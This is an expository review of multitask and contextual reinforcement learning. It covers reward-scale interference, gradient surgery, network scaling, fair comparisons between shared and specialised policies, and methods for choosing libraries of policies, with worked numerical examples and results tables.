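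At some point the benchmark's developers replaced its reward functions without clearly recording the change. For a task in which the arm picks up an object and puts it elsewhere, the old reward rose to about 1,200 per step, and the new one never exceeds 10. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) reran several methods with both reward functions in *Meta-World+*. The table gives success rates on MT10 for three networks designed for multitask learning.

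| Network | Published | Rerun, old rewards | Rerun, new rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

Soft Modularization does slightly better than MOORE when both use the new rewards. MOORE leads by 17 points in the published figures, but those use the old rewards for Soft Modularization and the new ones for MOORE. PaCo's score dropped in the rerun partly because the rerun left out extra training techniques used in its published version.

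On the new rewards, the success rate of a standard multitask agent fell as the number of tasks grew from 10 to 25 to 50. McLean and colleagues suspect that the network was too small. Harder tasks could also explain part of the fall, because the three sets contain different tasks, and for the set of 25 the researchers deliberately chose 13 tasks that their earlier agent had failed to solve. They didn't train specialised policies, so these results only compare ways of sharing.

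### Why tasks interfere

Changing the rewards had such a large effect because a shared network mostly learns the task with the larger rewards. If one task's rewards are 120 times larger than another's, the errors in its value predictions are also about 120 times larger, and so are the resulting gradients.

Unequal reward scales also change which shared policy is best. Suppose the one-number example has only two tasks, with $\theta=0.1$ and $\theta=0.9$. The best shared choice is 0.5, and the loss on each task is 0.16. If the second task's rewards are 120 times as large, the best shared choice moves to 0.89, and the loss on the first task rises to 0.63.

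Two tasks can also interfere when their rewards are on the same scale. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) calls the gradients of two tasks conflicting if the cosine of the angle between them is negative, which means that a small step that improves one task makes the other worse. Its remedy, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part. If the gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$ conflict, it replaces $g_i$ with

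$$g_i-\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\,g_j,$$

which is the component of $g_i$ at right angles to $g_j$. It does the same for every pair of tasks and then adds up the results.

For example, suppose a policy has two weights and the gradients are $(1,0)$ for the first task and $(-1,1)$ for the second. Their plain average is $(0,0.5)$. A small step in this direction improves the second task at a rate of 0.5 but does not improve the first. PCGrad changes the gradients to $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(0,1)$, with an average of $(0.25,0.75)$. The second task still improves at a rate of 0.5, and the first now improves at a rate of 0.25.

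PCGrad can also stop too early. In the example with $\theta=0.1$ and $\theta=0.9$, a policy that starts at $a=0$ first moves up, because this improves both tasks. Once it passes 0.1, the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so PCGrad reduces both to zero. The policy stays at about 0.1, with an average return of 0.68, while plain averaging would take it to 0.5, with an average return of 0.84. With thousands of weights, gradients are rarely exact opposites, so this is unlikely in practice, but the known convergence guarantee does not rule it out. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes a different correction, notes that the convergence proof for PCGrad covers only two tasks with convex losses. The proof also guarantees only that PCGrad reaches a point where no small step improves both tasks.

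### Plain averaging with good tuning

Corrections like PCGrad need a separate gradient for every task, which takes extra memory and time. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compares them with simply minimising the sum of the task losses. With standard regularisation and stabilisation techniques from single-task learning, the simple method matched or beat the more complex ones on popular supervised and reinforcement learning problems. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues suggest that many of the corrections work partly as regularisers, which would explain why ordinary regularisation can replace them.

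Results on Meta-World are more mixed. In McLean and colleagues' reruns, PCGrad was one of the two best methods on MT10 with either set of rewards. On MT50 it also did better than most of the others, but by much less with the new rewards, possibly because part of its advantage came from compensating for differences in reward scale, which the new rewards had already reduced. McLean and colleagues couldn't reproduce PCGrad's published success rates, probably because the original work used a version of Meta-World that is no longer available.

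Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model for All Tasks*, tried another correction, which reweights the tasks' gradients during training. It made each training step about 40% slower and helped on only some Atari games, so they dropped it.

A similar objection applies to special network designs, which may help because they have more weights rather than because of their structure. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), largely the same team that reran the Meta-World methods, tested this in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*. They widened a plain network with three hidden layers to match the number of weights in each special design. The plain network matched or beat Soft Modularization, PaCo and MOORE on both MT10 and MT50.

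### Do larger networks remove the deficit?

In the same experiments, widening the plain network further kept raising the success rate, but by less each time. Nearly all of the benefit came from widening the value network. Shrinking the policy network to 400 or 200 units per layer while keeping the value network at 1,024 barely changed the success rate, but shrinking the value network instead lowered it substantially. This makes sense because the value network has to predict returns for every task, which is usually harder than choosing good actions.

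Training on more tasks seems to keep more of a large network in use. On MT10, the largest networks had the highest share of dormant units, which barely respond to any input. Dormant units suggest that a network is losing its ability to learn. On MT50, almost no units were dormant at any network size.

*Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (Nauman, Cygan and colleagues, 2025) compares large shared networks directly with specialised ones. Its method, BRC, changes a standard algorithm in three ways. It uses a much larger value network with regularised layers. It divides each task's rewards by the largest return seen so far on that task, and trains the network to predict which of 101 ranges the return will fall into instead of a single number. It also gives the network a learned list of 32 numbers for each task, which identifies the current task to the policy.

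On every benchmark, the shared policy matched or beat specialised policies trained by the same method. With the ordinary algorithm, however, sharing lowered the average score. Specialised networks stopped improving at about 64 million weights, while the shared network was still improving at more than 250 million. When each task had its own output layer instead of the learned lists, the shared policy beat the specialised ones only above a certain size. The proportion of conflicting gradients fell as the networks grew. On 20 humanoid tasks, the shared network needed about half as many time steps per task as the best specialised methods and one-fortieth as many updates in total.

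In one experiment, Nauman and colleagues trained on 3, 6 or 9 humanoid tasks and found that return on the 3 tasks common to all the runs rose with the number of tasks, most clearly for the largest networks. A blind policy might not benefit in the same way, because it lacks BRC's learned task embeddings.

Size doesn't remove the deficit everywhere. The researchers report that tasks for the same robot body usually help each other, but that combining different bodies helps only in some cases. On 26 Atari games, which have little in common, the comparison depends on how the scores are summarised. The shared network had a higher mean score than the specialised networks (0.849 against 0.667, where 1 is human performance), but the specialised networks did better on 15 of the 26 games. (The true count may be 14, because the specialised scores for Ms. Pac-Man and Kung-Fu Master are identical, which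 is probably a copying error.) In Boxing, the shared network scored 45.1 and the specialised one −0.1, while a human scores 12.1. This one game accounts for about 0.14 of the 0.18 difference between the means.

Pu and colleagues found a similar split on the same games with a different method, an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. Their first shared agent learned Pong easily, but on harder games such as Seaquest its score rose and then collapsed as many of its units became dormant. They then replaced parts of the network with "experts" that each process only some of the inputs. Tasks that use entirely different experts don't update the same weights in those parts, so their gradients can't conflict there. The new agent, ScaleZero, had a mean score of 0.39, compared with 0.38 for 26 specialised agents. Its median was 0.16, compared with 0.21 for the specialised agents,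 so on a typical game the specialised agent still did better.

On 18 control tasks, the specialised agents had a mean return of 787 and ScaleZero 770. The specialised agents did better on 11 of the tasks and ScaleZero on 5, mostly by small margins. Three quarters of the difference in means came from one task, in which a robotic finger has to spin an object. ScaleZero has a separate input network for each control task, so it isn't a shared policy in the strict sense and couldn't be used on a new task without further training.

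### What makes a comparison fair

The results above depend heavily on how much data each approach gets. A researcher can give every policy the same amount of data, as Valcarcel Macua and colleagues did, or give every task the same amount, as Nauman and colleagues did. In the one-number example, 25 specialised policies with 3 episodes each lost 0.333 on average, compared with 0.093 for the shared policy. If each specialised policy instead gets 75 episodes, as many as the shared policy has in total, its loss falls to 0.013. A designer with a fixed number of episodes should compare the approaches using the same total for each, while one with unlimited simulation may only want to know the best return each can reach.

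The same choice arises when counting weights. If a shared network is as large as each of 20 specialised ones, the specialised set has 20 times as many weights. The count also depends on whether it includes the value network, which an agent such as BRC needs only during training. BRC's policy network has layers of 256 units, compared with 4,096 in its value network, so storing 20 specialised policies would take little memory.

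Shared and specialised policies also need to be compared on the same version of the environment and tuned with similar care. McLean and colleagues recommend that researchers run competing methods themselves, since copying published scores contributed to the confusion over Meta-World. Nauman and colleagues ran their own specialised policies with BRC but took the Meta-World scores for PCGrad and PaCo from an earlier paper, so their comparison with specialised policies is stronger evidence than their comparison with PCGrad and PaCo. In the Acrobot experiment, the researchers tuned the two shared methods separately but gave the specialised policies the settings chosen for the centralised method. The specialised policies might have done better with their own settings.

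Most importantly, the test tasks have to match the intended use. Apart from the Acrobot tests, all the comparisons between shared and specialised policies in this section used the training tasks. They measure how much performance is lost by sharing one policy, and a network that used separate weights for each task could do well on those tasks without generalising at all.

Scores on unseen tasks are much lower when the tasks are varied. *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 200 tasks with many different robots. On the 28 unseen tasks in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, MR.Q scored only 0.13 zero-shot, compared with 0.09 for Newt, Hansen and colleagues' method. After 200,000 more training steps on each new task, MR.Q scored 0.62. By then the policy was specialised,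 although it had started from shared weights. Nauman and colleagues also found that starting this way led to faster learning and better final results than training a specialised policy from scratch.

A shared policy does much better when the new tasks resemble the old ones. Nauman and colleagues trained a policy to manipulate objects of 85 shapes with a simulated hand, then froze its weights and tested it on 29 new shapes. The new shapes had no learned lists, so the researchers tried the lists of the training shapes and kept the best one for each new shape. This took only 300 time steps of data, and the policy succeeded more than 90% of the time. Even a list picked at random worked for most of the new shapes.

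On a new task, the evaluator also has to choose which specialised policy to use. In the Acrobot experiment, the researchers picked one at random, which is reasonable if nobody can measure the new robot's mass and length. In the one-number example, a random choice loses 0.167, while the fully trained policy for the nearest of 25 sampled tasks loses only about 0.001 on a new task. But choosing the nearest policy requires knowing $\theta$, and an evaluator who knows it should give it to the shared policy too.

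## If one policy is not enough, how many are?

A designer can compromise between one shared policy and a specialised policy for every task by training K policies, each on a single task, and using each one on the tasks nearest its own. In the one-number example, where the loss is the squared distance between the chosen number and θ, the best K training tasks are the midpoints of K equal intervals. Every new task then lies within $1/(2K)$ of a training task, so the loss is at most $1/(4K^2)$ and averages $1/(12K^2)$. The table compares this choice with K training tasks drawn at random.

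| Policies K | Evenly placed, average loss | Evenly placed, worst loss | Placed at random, average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.063 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 0.0033 | 0.010 | 0.018 |
| 15 | 0.0004 | 0.0011 | 0.0022 |

Five evenly placed policies keep every loss within 0.01. These figures assume that each policy is perfect on its own task and that θ is known. Under these assumptions, a single policy conditioned on θ would lose nothing, so a library of policies is mainly useful when one network can't learn all the tasks well.

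### Covering numbers

Preiss and Sukhatme (2021), in *Suboptimal coverings for continuous spaces of control tasks*, define the α-suboptimal covering number as the size of the smallest set of policies such that, on every task, at least one of them has a cost no more than α times the optimum. They also propose it as a measure of how complex a conditioned policy has to be, because a set of policies with a rule for switching between them is itself a conditioned policy.

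They study a system with a single state variable, $\dot x = ax+bu$, where the actuator strength $b$ lies between $1/M$ and 1. Because time is continuous, any sufficiently large gain stabilises every task, but a gain that is too large for the task wastes control effort. They prove that the covering number grows as the logarithm of $M$ when $a=1$ and $\alpha$ is at least 1.5, because each controller suits a range of $b$ with a fixed ratio between its ends. With $a=1$ and $\alpha=2$, their cost formula gives a ratio of about 6, so two controllers are enough for a tenfold range of $b$, three for a hundredfold range and four for a thousandfold range.

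If $b$ can take any value between −1 and 1 except zero, no finite library is enough. A gain $k$ stabilises a task only if $|bk|$ is greater than $a$, so any finite set of gains fails when $b$ is close enough to zero. Preiss and Sukhatme compare crossing zero to reversing the direction of an actuator's force. The reversal alone does not rule out a finite library, because if $|b|$ is always at least $1/M$, doubling the number of controllers used for one sign covers both.

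The obvious construction for several parameters is a grid. Preiss and Sukhatme tried one on a quadrotor helicopter whose thrust, roll, pitch and yaw control each vary tenfold in strength. Four controllers along each axis, 256 in all, kept every cost within twice the optimum. The figure of 256 is only an upper limit on the covering number, and the grid was finer than necessary where control was strong, since costs there were at most about 1.4 times the optimum. The number of controllers grew roughly as the logarithm of the range, but the data don't rule out faster growth, as the fourth power of the logarithm.

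They also found that in some systems with two parameters, the tasks one controller performs well on form two separate regions. A policy can then work on a distant task but do badly on one in between.

### Transfer in one direction only

The covering number requires the optimal cost of every task, which is rarely known when the policies are neural networks. Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization*, instead measure how much return a policy loses when it moves from its training task to another task. Training is partly random, so they consider the set $\Pi(\theta)$ of all policies that it might produce on task θ, for example with different random seeds. The signed divergence from θ to θ′ is the largest loss among them:

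$$D(\theta;\theta')=\sup_{\pi\in\Pi(\theta)}\big(J_\theta(\pi)-J_{\theta'}(\pi)\big).$$

The tolerance set of θ contains every task θ′ for which this loss is at most ε. The task-space complexity is the smallest number of training tasks whose tolerance sets together include every task. Finding this number is a set-cover problem, where the goal is to cover a collection of items with as few of the available sets as possible.

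A two-action example shows why the divergence needs a direction. In task 1, action A gives a reward of 10 and action B gives 0. In task 2, A gives 5 and B gives 8. The only two policies are always choosing A and always choosing B. Moving from task 1 to task 2 lowers the first policy's reward by 5 and raises the second's by 8, so $D(1;2)=5$. Moving the other way lowers the second policy's reward by 8, so $D(2;1)=8$. With a tolerance of 6, training on task 1 covers both tasks, but training on task 2 does not. A symmetric distance can't show which task to train on.

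The measure compares a policy only with its own return on the training task, so it shares a weakness with the generalisation gap. A policy that does equally badly on every task has a divergence of zero and covers the whole family by itself. In the example, the best policy for task 1 loses 5 when it moves to task 2, but its return there is only 3 below the best possible.

If the loss grows by at most $L$ per unit of distance, each training task covers at least a ball of radius $\varepsilon/L$ around it. The number of balls needed to cover a space with $d$ parameters grows as $\varepsilon^{-d}$. If each parameter runs from 0 to 1, the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and the loss grows by 1 per unit of distance in every direction, the task-space complexity is between 5 and 11 for one parameter, between 32 and 154 for two, and between about 2,000 and 47,000 for four.

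The number of policies needed can be much smaller, because the lower bound holds only if, in every direction away from the training task, at least one of the possible policies loses return at a steady rate. In the one-number example, the loss grows with the square of the distance, so the number of policies grows only as $1/(2\sqrt\varepsilon)$, and halving the tolerance requires about 40% more policies instead of twice as many.

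### Four controllers or 139

Cho, Zhang and colleagues choose training tasks with a greedy algorithm. It repeatedly picks the task whose tolerance set covers the most uncovered tasks, until every task is covered. On a grid of 400 tasks, it never picks more than about seven times the smallest number of training tasks that could cover the grid.

The experiments use two systems, each with two varying parameters. The first is a mass on a spring with a damper, whose stiffness and damping vary. Its controllers are optimal linear controllers with small random errors added. The second is a cart-pole, whose pole length and cart mass vary. Its policies are neural networks, five per task, and the tolerance is 100 time steps of balancing. The table shows how many training tasks cover the whole grid.

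| System | Tasks in the grid | Random choice, balls | Greedy choice, balls | Greedy choice, exact tolerance sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, spring and damper | 10,000 | 296 | 139 | 4 |
| Cart-pole | 400 | 290 | 229 | 31 |

The "balls" columns approximate each tolerance set by a circle whose radius comes from the estimated rate of loss. This is reliable, since the circles met the tolerance on all 2,780 new tasks tested in the first system and on 99.5% of 4,580 in the second. However, the circles can leave out much of the tolerance set, because each must be small enough for the direction in which return falls fastest, and the sets are often long and thin. One cart-pole policy, for example, tolerated changes in cart mass far better than changes in pole length.

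Finding the exact sets requires testing every policy on every task in the grid. The sets also show how far the policies transfer, and a library of 31 policies for 400 cart-poles is much more useful than one of 229. But these figures count only the policies that the designer keeps. To choose the 31, the algorithm first trains five policies on each of the 400 tasks, which takes 2,000 training runs of a million steps each. A designer who has already done those runs saves only storage by keeping fewer policies.

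### Choosing the next training task

Cho, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this expense by training one policy at a time and predicting where the next one would help most. Their method, MBTL, combines two models. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a function from a few measured points, predicts the return $\mu(\theta)$ that training on task θ would reach and the uncertainty $\sigma(\theta)$ of that prediction. A straight line predicts the loss from transfer, so a policy trained on θ loses $c\,|\theta-\theta'|$ on task θ′. If $J_{\text{lib}}(\theta')$ is the best return of any existing policy on θ′, the value of training on θ is

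$$\mathbb E_{\theta'}\Big[\max\big(0,\ \mu(\theta)+\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(\theta)-c\,|\theta-\theta'|-J_{\text{lib}}(\theta')\big)\Big].$$

The method next trains on the task with the highest value. The σ term, weighted by β, favours tasks in regions where the method has little information.

Suppose that every task can be trained to a return of 1, that θ lies between 0 and 1, and that $c=1$. If the first policy is trained at θ = 0.5, the rule without the uncertainty term picks 1/6 or 5/6 next, and then the other, so the three policies are evenly spaced. The spacing becomes uneven when some tasks are easier to train on than others, because a policy with a high return on its own task can also be the best one for neighbouring tasks.

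The straight line is a rough model. In many of the test problems, the correlation between predicted and measured losses was between 0.3 and 0.5, and for HalfCheetah it was close to zero. The line also gives the same prediction for both directions of transfer. In traffic-signal control, policies trained with light traffic did worse in heavy traffic, the kind of one-way failure the signed divergence detects.

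Cho, Li and colleagues tested MBTL on 10 traffic problems and 12 control problems. Each problem varies one parameter, such as the speed limit or the length of a pole, over 40 to 100 values. The table shows average normalised scores for libraries of 15 policies.

| Method | Policies trained per problem | Traffic | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate policy for each task | 40 to 100 | 0.678 | 0.809 |
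| One conditioned policy for all tasks | 1 | 0.606 | 0.696 |
| 15 training tasks chosen at random | 15 | 0.759 | 0.890 |
| 15 training tasks chosen by MBTL | 15 | 0.767 | 0.900 |
| 15 chosen with every result known (oracle) | 40 to 100 | 0.785 | 0.930 |

A library of 15 beat both a single policy and a full set of specialised policies. Choosing the policies at random gave about nine tenths of MBTL's improvement over the specialised policies, and did better than MBTL on 5 of the 22 problems. This matches the one-number example, where a random library of 15 has about six times the loss of an evenly spaced one, but both losses are tiny. With five policies, the difference in loss is 0.015, about eight times the difference with 15. Careful choice should therefore matter most when training is expensive and the library has to be small.

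The 15 policies did better than policies trained separately on each task, partly because training from scratch sometimes fails, even on cart-pole. When it does, a good policy from a neighbouring task does better than the task's own. The scoring also favours the library. Each task's score is the highest measured return of any of the 15 policies, which measurement noise raises, while the separate policies get one attempt each. In practice, someone would have to try all 15 policies on a new task or choose one based on θ, and the table doesn't include the loss from choosing wrongly.

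### The factor of 43

Cho, Li and colleagues report that MBTL needs up to 43 times fewer samples than separate or multitask training. This figure is a ratio of numbers of policies, not of time steps. For each problem, they divide the number of tasks by the number of policies MBTL needs to match the better of the two baselines. For two HalfCheetah problems, MBTL needed an average of 2.33 policies over three repetitions, and 100/2.33 is about 43. The ratio was 50 for a third problem and ranged from 3 to 50 over all 22 problems, with a median of about 21.

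If every run has the same length, the ratio is a fair measure of how much training data the library saves over separate training. But in the two problems behind the figure of 43, the single multitask policy was the better baseline, scoring 0.72 and 0.70 compared with 0.67 and 0.66 for the separate policies. The ratio still divides 100 runs by the library's 2.33, so the saving over the multitask policy would be 43 only if that policy's one run used as many steps as 100 ordinary runs. If it used as many as one ordinary run, the library would need more than twice as much data as the multitask policy.

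### More than one parameter

MBTL was designed for a single varying parameter. *Structure Detection for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Cho and Wu, 2026) extends it by first detecting how policies transfer in the given problem. If the return falls away from a peak at the training task, a pattern they call "Mountain", the method chooses training tasks by clustering. If some tasks are much harder than others, as in a benchmark of driving through road intersections, it uses the Gaussian process. They report a score 12.49% higher than the best earlier version of MBTL. The scale runs from a random baseline to an oracle that picks each task greedily, so the percentage doesn't translate directly into return.

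*Task Specialization Fine-Tuning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead starts by training one shared policy on the whole family, then makes several copies and continues training each on its own group of tasks. The copies share a fixed budget of further training. For each copy and task, the method fits an exponential curve to the results so far. It uses these curves to predict how many tasks each possible split of the budget would bring above a required return, and gives more training to the copies with the best prospects. It then updates the curves and repeats.

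The table gives the percentage of tasks on which at least one policy reaches the required return. The Ant tasks differ in gravity and friction, and the vehicle-routing tasks differ in vehicle capacity and customer locations. There are ten copies for Meta-World and four for the other problems.

| Problem | Shared policy | Shared policy, trained further | Copies, budget split at random | Copies, budget split by the method | Copies, best split in hindsight |
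|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle routing | 6.8 | 11.0 | 12.9 | 26.4 | 32.5 |
| Cart-pole | 66.6 | 74.5 | 82.4 | 87.6 | 90.5 |
| Ant | 31.1 | 31.1 | 45.7 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Meta-World | 58.0 | 60.0 | 71.2 | 74.0 | 86.0 |

In Meta-World and cart-pole, most of the gain over the shared policy came from having several copies, as it did with MBTL. In vehicle routing and Ant, the split of the budget mattered more. A small improvement can lift a task over the threshold, so the percentages can exaggerate the difference in return. In Meta-World, the share of tasks above the threshold rose by 14 points, while the average success rate rose only from 0.68 to 0.72.

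The method also tests every copy on every task after each unit of training. These tests don't count towards the budget, and the final percentages are for the same tasks. The results show that copies can do better than one policy on a known list of tasks, but don't measure performance on held-out tasks. In another experiment, with a language model, four copies met the required scores on 5 of 9 sets of reasoning problems, compared with 2 of 9 for an even split of the budget. That comparison didn't include a shared policy trained further, so it doesn't show whether copies are better than sharing.

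### Too many policies for the training tasks

With a limited number of training tasks, a larger library of policies can do worse on new tasks. Ge, Lanier and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Policy Committees for Effective Personalization in MDPs with Diverse Tasks*, group similar tasks into K clusters and train one policy for each. They aim for a library with a nearly optimal policy for most new tasks, not all of them. In their example, five tasks have target speeds of 10, 12, 20, 22 and 100, and a policy succeeds if it comes within 1 of the target. Two policies, at 11 and 21, succeed on four of the five tasks. Standard clustering by squared distance would put 100 in its own cluster and give the other four tasks one policy at 16, and that policy would fail on all four.

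When tasks differ only in their rewards, there is a proven guarantee on the share of new tasks that a set of policies will cover. It depends on the number of sampled tasks and not on the size of the state space, but it is weak at realistic sample sizes. Even if three policies could cover every task, about 8,300 sampled tasks would guarantee coverage of only 54% of new ones with 95% confidence, and 30 sampled tasks would guarantee nothing.

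Ge and colleagues' main experiment used 30 Meta-World tasks for training and 20 others for testing. A language model turned a written description of each task into a list of 50 numbers, which the clustering used as task parameters. After a short period of further training on the new tasks, libraries of one, two, three and four policies had success rates of 0.31, 0.50, 0.62 and 0.35. An ordinary shared policy, trained by the same algorithm they used within each cluster, reached 0.43. The library of one did worse than this, possibly because the clustering leaves out tasks far from the cluster's centre. They attribute the drop from three policies to four to each cluster having fewer training tasks, which weakens each policy's ability to generalise.

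The best number of policies, K, therefore depends on both the number of training tasks and how much they differ. A covering number leaves out the effect of the number of training tasks because it is calculated as if every policy were already trained.

A larger library also makes it harder to choose a policy for a new task whose parameter is unknown. Ge and colleagues run each policy for the same number of episodes on the new task and keep the one with the highest average return, so the total number of episodes grows in proportion to K. In their proof, they consider two policies at a time. To keep the same confidence with a larger library, the number of episodes per policy also has to grow with the logarithm of K.
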